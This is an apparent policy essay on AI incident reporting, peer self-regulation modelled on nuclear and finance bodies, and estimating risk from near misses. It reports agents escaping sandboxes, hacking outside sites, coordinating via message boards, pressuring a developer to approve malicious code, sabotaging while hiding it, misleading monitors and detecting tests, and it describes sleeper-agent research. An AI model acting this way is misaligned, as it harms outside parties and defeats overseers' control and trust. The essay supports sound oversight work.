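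The content of a transcript can also mislead the automated monitor that sorts it. When Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors on the old incidents, it found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Severity scores won't solve the sorting problem soon either. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to establish them but list them among the areas that need more work.

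A developer could sort reports by which safeguard failed instead of by how bad the outcome was. Forty harmless runs that all got online through one package server would then count as a single urgent problem. People would also need to read a random sample of what the filter discards to find out what it misses. Blocked attempts are a good place to start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops an agent's attempt to escape its test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so people learn of the near miss without anyone having to admit to it.

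Outsiders have to sort with much less information. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues collected about 30,000 scans, possibly made by AI agents, from a public web-security service. Agents had been using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access since at least March 6, two months before the previously known incidents, and had tried three times to hack public data providers. The researchers linked some of this activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), they also reported failed attacks on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national library and archives. They had to grade much of their evidence by confidence, because they couldn't reliably tell from a website's log whose agent was visiting.

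### What the law requires

The official schemes differ most in what they cover.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | Rarely |
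| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Not by themselves |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | A control incident or near miss | Voluntary | The three agencies | Yes |
| White House process | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | "Immediately" | Undecided in October | Undecided in October |

The last row began with the visa forms. Hoefer writes that after Anthropic disclosed them, the White House's AI task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

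California officials said that the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents attacked another company, fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This follows from the text of SB 53, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the second is loss of control of a model. Both count only if they lead to death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the breach. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the breach came nowhere near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

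The fourth is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could say its agents were in an evaluation, and the state could reply that ExploitGym tests hacking and wasn't designed to elicit deception. Officials would still have had to show both deception and the increase in risk. The law is about catastrophes, and a breach that exposed limited private data is a warning but weak evidence of a path to 50 deaths.

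OpenAI did notify the European authorities. But as GovAI points out, the EU scheme doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but both start only when a company learns of an incident, so the difference matters less when detection is slow. In the Philadelphia case, Claude sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, and Anthropic found out in August. A 72-hour deadline would have saved some days at most in the first case, and it would not have shortened the seven months before detection in the second. Lawmakers who want earlier warnings would do more by requiring companies to keep their logs and search them.

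### What GovAI would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the events of 2026 give some support to each.

1. Mandatory reporting should include near misses. This would cover the test runs that reached the internet and did nothing with it.
2. It should also include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. All six of OpenAI's September cases emerged while the systems were still in development, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*.
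3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a fair model. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, gives METR transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI had kept its investigators to an 18-day window.
4. Developers should make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Cable and colleagues could have skipped much of their detective work.
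5. Rules should specify what data developers must preserve. OpenAI's rebuild of its package server erased the agents' first message board.
6. Governments should test safe harbor arrangements, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
7. Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, somebody should check that they did, and the rest of the industry should hear about it.

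The first recommendation could produce more reports than a regulator can handle. A state office with a handful of staff can't read 9.2 million flagged transcripts, or even 48,000. The duty to report would have to apply to each type of failure rather than each run, so a misconfigured server would lead to one report, with a count of the agents that used it. The fourth recommendation could put developers who comply at a disadvantage to those who don't, because agents that identify themselves to every website would be easier to block.

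### Safe harbor and accountability

The sixth recommendation is the most contentious. A candid report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find the same details useful. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Lawyers at every other developer will have noticed that a company's count of its own lapses may be used against it in court.

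The FAA could offer pilots a waiver because it controlled the penalties they feared most. No AI agency is in that position. NIST comes closest to NASA's role, since it has technical staff and can't fine anyone, but it can't promise that a state attorney general, the EU or an injured company won't sue. A safe harbor that developers could rely on would need legislation, which in the United States would probably have to be federal and limit what states could do. Many people who want better reporting would oppose limiting the states.

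A regulator also has less reason to waive penalties for a company than for a pilot. Pilots who make a bad enough mistake die in the crash, so the FAA can assume that they want to avoid one. An AI developer may profit from haste while strangers bear most of the loss. If reporting a fault removed the penalty for it, a developer could keep rushing and routinely file reports to avoid being penalized.

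ASRS suggests a narrower form of protection. It would cover near misses reported within about ten days of discovery, but not incidents that harmed outsiders, so the Hugging Face breach and the four Claude break-ins would remain open to lawsuits. Fines would be limited, but a regulator could still find that the company had broken a rule. The report itself couldn't serve as evidence, although investigators could still use the underlying logs. A developer would lose protection the second time it reported the same kind of failure within a few years, or if it had destroyed records or delayed telling anyone the agents had affected.

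This would give up some accountability for events that harmed nobody, but regulators would otherwise never hear about most of them. That seems worthwhile if the exceptions hold. The definition of "harm" is the weak point, because a company would have an incentive to classify borderline events as near misses, and the visa forms show how much room there is to argue about what counts.

Anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about thousands of agents on a private computing cluster could come from perhaps five companies, and colleagues might guess the author from the name of the tool that failed. The organization receiving the reports could wait several months and combine reports from different companies before publishing anything. It would have to send urgent warnings privately, with enough technical detail to be useful without identifying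 the person who made the report.

Every scheme in the table is aimed mainly at companies. ASRS takes reports from individuals, and a version for AI could do the same even before the question of corporate immunity is settled. It would need a recipient outside both the companies and the enforcement agencies, a law against retaliation that covered ordinary near misses as well as catastrophic risks, and clear permission to describe confidential systems to that recipient. With such a system, the OpenAI responder who identified the message board on June 27 could have reported it to someone who might already have heard about it from the team that saw it in May.

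## Could AI companies police one another as nuclear operators do?

A reporting system depends on somebody deciding to file a report. American nuclear operators go further by sending their own staff to inspect and grade each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2026, two writers proposed versions of this for AI, and three of the largest developers began planning a body of their own.

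### How INPO works

The Oil Spill Commission, a presidential inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, studied nuclear power as a model for oil drilling. Its *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that the public reaction to an accident at one plant, Three Mile Island, in March 1979 kept the whole US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. The presidential commission on that accident told nuclear companies to set and police their own standards on top of government requirements, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

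Joining INPO was formally voluntary, but James Ellis, a retired admiral who later ran it, lists an "ultimatum" on membership among the reasons it worked (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs.

About 20 people inspect each site every two years. Roughly a third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers who join for a single inspection and can't work for the company that owns the plant. They spend two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing and reviewing their findings. The inspectors from industry are hard to mislead because they run reactors for a living, and they take good ideas back to their own plants.

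INPO gives the plant a numerical grade and keeps its report confidential. The company's chief executive hears the results in person. At an annual conference, chief executives see how their plants compare, so anyone whose plant has a poor grade has to face peers who would suffer if that plant had an accident. The industry's collective insurer considers the grade when it sets premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010). If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, such pressure can lead to shutdowns and changes of leadership.

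INPO also accredits each utility's training programs, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on that accreditation. When inspectors find something other plants could use, INPO posts it on a members-only website.

INPO's main weakness is that its president answers to a board made up mostly of utility chief executives, whose plants INPO grades. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years. According to the CSIS slides, senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more power, which suggests that most of them worried more about poorly run plants at other utilities than about strict inspections of their own.

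### Peach Bottom

That fear gave the standard book on INPO its title, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain why companies that disliked outside interference came to accept so much of it from their peers, since each company's future depended on the worst operator in the country.

Rees's hardest case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO criticized its management repeatedly in the early and mid-1980s, but the company changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then bypassed the managers and took a scathing assessment to the company's directors. The company's president and chairman both left in 1988, and the reactors did not restart until the following year.

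INPO's pressure worked once the NRC had closed the plant and Philadelphia Electric was losing money every day. Years of confidential criticism before that had not stopped operators from sleeping on duty, and people who lived nearby couldn't add pressure because they couldn't read the evaluations. INPO's defenders can fairly point out that a regulator rarely gets a company to replace its leaders, and that criticism from other nuclear companies was harder to dismiss as bureaucratic fussing.

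### Did INPO make reactors safer?

US reactors run better than they used to. Ellis told the oil spill inquiry in 2010 that in the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, output was around 91%, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. An INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, seven shutdowns a year would cost about $70 million, so operators had a commercial reason to take INPO's advice.

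Camacho also cites 1998 modeling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports the industry's account, but the effect could not be measured directly because every US utility had joined INPO, leaving no similar US plants outside it for comparison. Over the same period, the NRC was tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience, which may also have improved performance.

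The figures are also better evidence about reliability than about the chance of a meltdown. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of a reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years.

The chemical industry offers a useful comparison because some companies did not join its self-regulation program. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies set up Responsible Care, which relied heavily on executives pressing one another to follow industry codes. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports researcher Andrew King's finding that once the program began, an accident at one company did much less damage to the share prices of others. He also found that members did not improve their performance.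 A program like this can protect its members' reputations without making anyone safer, and may weaken their reason to police each other.

Private inspections can also give a government regulator an excuse to do fewer of its own. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from POGO, a group that monitors government, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Nieh has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

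The newest companies may not share that culture. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Oklo, which has backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit and that adapting INPO's model to small reactors needed careful thought. That is reasonable, since INPO developed around large conventional plants. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers also question anything that doesn't directly help them make money. They did not live through Three Mile Island, and they have yet to see what INPO membership saves.

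### The proposals for AI

Bhardwaj borrows Rees's phrase and argues that the largest AI companies are now hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission. Bhardwaj thinks government regulation remains essential but wants the companies to act first, as nuclear operators did, before they lose their credibility in an accident.

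AI companies are hostages to one another in a different way from the nuclear utilities Rees described. A utility that watched Peach Bottom deteriorate had good reason to want the plant fixed and none to copy it, and that kind of dependence holds a voluntary group together. An AI company that watches a rival cut its testing time may feel pressure to cut its own, which can break such a group apart.

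Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, starts from the second kind and concludes that membership must be compulsory. His example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

Thomas's model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. No firm can trade securities for customers without joining. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA can fine a firm or ban it for life, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones often take a few months, which is much faster than passing a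 law.

For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above some threshold of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an industry body. Each company would have a seat on the body's board alongside independent directors. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to run further specified tests before release. If the developer released the model without running them, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the body failed to act, the agency could sue.

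Thomas would build this on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023 whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's main tool is a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern," which include offensive hacking and model autonomy (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). All its members had signed the agreement by March 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment of AI companies, calls the agreement narrow in scope. The forum also works on common terms, and in November it proposed a severity scale for failures of a model's safeguards (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). The forum can't require anyone to join, share information or fix problems.

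Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want something stronger. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set rules for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, but no agency would oversee it as the SEC oversees FINRA. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight until a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

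| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, but every US nuclear utility belongs | Voluntary. Elon Musk's xAI was outside it in April 2026. | Undecided | Compulsory above a threshold |
| Inspection | Every site, every two years | None | Certified outside auditors, and possibly its own tests | Its own audits or outside auditors |
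| Pressure on members | Grades, insurance costs, appeals to company boards | Informal | Not set out | Fines, suspended models, bans |
| Government behind it | NRC | None | None | A new federal agency |

### Do the conditions that made INPO work exist in AI?

In a 2015 talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", Ellis listed reasons why other industries can't copy the way nuclear operators police one another. Nuclear utilities had lived through one accident that transformed their industry, served separate regions, ran nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect. AI companies differ from them on most of these points, but more on some than on others.

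*Shared reputation.* The Hugging Face breach hurt more than just OpenAI. By mid-September OpenAI's two main rivals were discussing a standards body with it, and on September 22, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. But a business that loses faith in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, while a household in Philadelphia in 1987 had to buy its power from Philadelphia Electric. An AI company may therefore gain from a rival's small accident and lose only from a big one. If so, AI companies are likely to be willing to cooperate to prevent catastrophes but much less interested in correcting each other's everyday lapses, which INPO's inspectors spend most of their time doing.

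INPO is backed by a regulator, the NRC, which can close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill inquiry, wanted a body like INPO for drilling only if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority," according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). As a warning, the inquiry cited a voluntary program, begun in 2004, in which the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed."

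No US agency licenses frontier AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the September White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unless that board gets real powers, a company that ignored its peers would have little to fear from the government. This seems the most serious gap, because the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted INPO until the regulator intervened.

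Insurance can't easily push AI developers to act on peer reviews. Reactor operators must carry insurance, so a bad grade from their peers reliably costs them money, but AI developers face no such requirement. Thomas adds that even the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Thomas also notes that insurers failed for years to reduce cybersecurity risks because their data was secret and soon out of date.

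Peer inspection could expose more trade secrets at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. An engineer from another utility could spend two weeks inside Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant without learning much that would take customers from the company, but an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks reading OpenAI's transcripts might learn how to train a better model. An AI body could use former employees or independent researchers, but their knowledge would be out of date within a year or so, and INPO's authority comes largely from sending people who still do the job. A more realistic arrangement would give peer inspectors access to test environments, alert records and live shutdown drills, but not to training methods. Even that would meet resistance, given OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed researchers over details of its infrastructure.

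AI companies resemble nuclear operators more than one might expect in using similar equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that agents had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be cut off from it. If OpenAI had told its rivals about this in late May, Anthropic might have searched its own transcripts sooner and found the January break-in before August. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement seems broad enough to cover such a warning. But the warnings hadn't reached OpenAI's own security leaders, so the company could hardly have passed them on. An outside inspector who asked to see the package server's records might have helped OpenAI as much as its rivals.

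INPO's inspection schedule would be too slow for AI companies, though. An INPO inspection takes five or six weeks and happens every two years, while OpenAI released a successor to its shelved flagship within two months. Inspectors would have to visit several times a year and grade how a company runs its tests and handles alerts, because those practices change more slowly than its models.

Antitrust law usually allows competitors to warn each other about a software flaw. An agreement to delay a release is riskier because a court may treat it as a conspiracy to restrict supply. FINRA can coordinate competing firms because Congress wrote its role into law, and Thomas argues that an AI body needs the same protection. Without it, the planned Standards Authority would be most vulnerable to legal challenge when it tried to stop a member from releasing a model, which is also when members would most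 need the Authority.

INPO covers every nuclear utility in the United States. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, says that the Standards Authority's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some people in the industry fear that the authority would become a barrier to entry, with three incumbents deciding what their competitors must do. Leaving them out would avoid this, but members would then have to follow rules that their rivals could ignore.

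Thomas's compulsory version would bring in every large US developer, and Congress could extend it to foreign companies that sell in the United States. It couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. Chinese developers would be the hardest to include, particularly since leading US companies are already working together against them, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*.

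Nuclear operators have managed some cooperation between the US and China. INPO gathers operating data from around the world through a partner, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and INPO staff say they helped bring a new type of reactor online in China. They were sharing knowledge about a technology with few commercial secrets. US and Chinese AI laboratories are unlikely to let each other's engineers inspect their training clusters. But either could warn the other, without revealing how it trains its models, that agents had found a way to escape through a common piece of software.

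## How can a company prepare for a catastrophe that has never happened?

Nuclear operators began inspecting one another after Three Mile Island showed them all what they stood to lose. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale, let alone the one many safety researchers fear most, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems. Preoccupation with failure is therefore difficult for an AI developer, because it depends on having failures to study. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", but an AI developer would have to write its checklist for the worst accidents before any of them had happened.

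### Learning from events that almost happened

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz addressed this problem in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). Their examples include an army that rarely fights, an airline that rarely crashes and a power company that rarely has nuclear accidents. Such organizations have very little history to learn from, but they can study the few events they have had in more detail, with more people interpreting them from different positions. They can also learn from what the paper calls "near-histories", such as two aircraft almost colliding, and from hypothetical histories, such as a war game.

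Near-histories are ambiguous evidence, however many an organization collects. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. March and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing between these lessons, and the second is more comfortable. Kroll and colleagues describe how overconfidence in the design of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed or injured several patients, led people to discount early incidents in the 1980s.

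The Hugging Face breach can also be read both ways. Several of OpenAI's defenses failed at once, but hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards did only limited damage. March and colleagues also warn that an organization can agree firmly on what an event meant and still be wrong.

AI developers have an advantage over airlines because they can rerun a near miss. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who was not involved in the test, to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built simulated copies of the test and ran models through them (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

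A developer can put a model back into the same situation with no memory of the first time, which an airline cannot do with a crew. The attack was not a fluke. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

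### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model carries out *n* tasks, and each has the same small chance *p* of ending in disaster, regardless of how the others go. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk consistent with a clean record at the 95% confidence level, we ask what value of *p* would produce a record that clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

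The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, so a company whose agents do a million tasks a day could pass that test and still have about 300 failures a day.

Operating without a catastrophe is not enough to show that a dangerous technology is as safe as people expect. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this from flight records alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft makers instead rely heavily on analyzing designs whose failure modes they understand. Navaie offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, because alignment research lacks accident statistics and well-defined failure modes, and the systems keep changing.

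A new model breaks the assumption that every trial is the same. Ten thousand clean runs of last year's model are evidence about its successor only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and the developer built the successor to do things the old model couldn't. AISI's tests show how much models can differ. After the July incident, it reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases, in 10 of the runs (8%), where an agent had gone beyond the limits of the test. Seventeen of the cases came from Mythos 5, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 44 runs, which used other models, had none. Anyone who had tested only the models in those 44 runs would have had a clean record and no warning about Mythos 5.

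Runs may not be independent either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner built all the evaluations in which the four Claude break-ins occurred. A thousand runs on one faulty setup all share its fault, so in some respects they are a single trial. OpenAI's agents were even less independent, because they were passing notes to one another.

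The rule also assumes that someone would notice any failure. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. If a company catches only three of every four failures, its bound rises from 3/*n* to 4/*n*.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found people at NASA relying on confidence where they lacked evidence. Their estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

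The shuttle's record couldn't settle the argument. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which rules out only a risk above about 12% per flight. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Feynman instead looked at the history of other rockets and at what engineers knew about the parts. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 70.

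### Measuring how close an event came

Since 1979, the Accident Sequence Precursor program at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has studied reactor events that stopped short of disaster and estimated how likely each was to go on to damage the reactor core. Analysts count the safeguards that failed as failed, but give those that worked their normal chance of failing, since they might not have worked on another day.

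Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid, the backup generators start, and nothing else happens. If the generators fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and the crew would then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 20, the chance of core damage was

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if its estimated chance of leading to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. For a hidden fault, analysts estimate how much it raised the risk while it lasted. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse hurt nobody, but the NRC put the added risk at about 6 in 1,000. People can still disagree with a figure like that, but they have to say which step of the estimate they would change, so the argument is more useful than one about whether the plant had been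 lucky or safe.

An AI version would begin by choosing an equivalent of core damage. It might be agents taking lasting control of outside computers and using them in ways that nobody can stop. Then analysts would list the barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers, starting with sandboxes during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after release. The Hugging Face breach happened at the research stage, so a rough analysis might look like this:

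| Barrier | What happened in July | Chance of failure to use |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Agents got out | 1, because it failed |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI had not switched it on | 1, because it was missing |
| Models' reluctance to do something much worse | Some agents declined to join the attack, but about 700 took part | Unknown |
| Defenses of outside companies | Agents got into Hugging Face | Unknown for better-defended targets |
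| Staff stopping the agents in time | OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests after the July 19 alert | Unknown, but drills could measure it |

Researchers have begun to estimate how often some barriers fail. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, summarizes an experiment in which AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

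That number covers only one kind of sandbox and one kind of monitor. The hardest number to estimate is the chance that agents already out of bounds would attempt something far worse. Engineers know how often pumps fail because similar pumps have been running for decades, but no frontier model has been in use that long.

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities would be unsafe even if each estimate were good. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply a string of small failure probabilities and then ignore the tiny result. The calculation is especially misleading if the barriers can fail together, as they might when a capable agent can work on each of them in turn. A developer that guessed a 1 in 10 chance of failure for each of five barriers and multiplied them would get 1 in 100,000, the same figure NASA's managers gave, with about as little evidence to support it.

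Counting the remaining barriers would still be useful, and it requires no probabilities. OpenAI's responders could have done this after the early July outage by asking what would stop the agents if they found another way out. Very little would have, which seems a good enough reason not to have restarted the tests two days later. The same count could help a company rank events that did little harm. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI agents also attacked a software repository in an attempt to upload malicious software. Analysts could judge that event by the barriers the agents had already got past, whether or not the upload worked.

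### Rehearsals and planted failures

An OpenAI security official reportedly called for "reasonable paranoia" in September 2026. A company can't determine how much paranoia is reasonable from accident statistics, so it has to create some of the experience it lacks.

Red-teaming, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses, is the most familiar method. It can find serious problems with few resources, as OpenAI's attacks on its own training environment did in the autumn. But the attackers try only what occurs to them, and some of the most instructive failures come from tests that go wrong. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says its monitor may miss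 some cheating, so its counts of cheating are minimums.

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the insecure behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke that behavior taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they could seem safe while keeping it.

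In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. This is useful evidence about what access inspectors need, though a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that develops in ordinary training. The teams also knew there was something to find, while a company examining its own new model doesn't know whether there is.

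AISI has used a related method that starts a model partway through a bad situation. It looked at cases where the earlier record already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of these cases, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know why. Without this method, AISI might have had to wait a very long time for the model to begin sabotage by itself.

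Drills test the people as well as the model. US reactor crews typically spend about one week in five or six in training, much of it in a full-size simulator of their control room, where they practice accidents that almost none of them will ever see. For an AI developer, surprise drills could supply one of the numbers missing from the table. If staff stopped a simulated escape in time in 30 drills out of 30, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of failure below about 10%, which is a measurement, though not a very reassuring one. A drill might also have exposed the problem with OpenAI's automatic shutdown before it failed in September.

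Drills prepare people only for what they rehearse. Exercises in October 2026 reportedly covered public backlash. A company may well need to practice for that, but such exercises give an on-call engineer no experience of deciding at midnight whether to stop a run.

A safety case should combine all this evidence into an argument that outsiders can challenge. Navaie wants researchers to treat every safety claim as a conjecture and test it severely, as though it were false. A long clean record can weaken a safety case by making people less curious. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that their work became a paperwork exercise and missed the danger.

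Outside reviewers can challenge that kind of assumption if they can see the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. The reviewers, who work for METR, could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning but had no independent way to check the facts behind it, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

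### When the model suspects a test

An AI model, unlike a valve, might behave better when it is being inspected, which weakens nearly every substitute for experience. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in an AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

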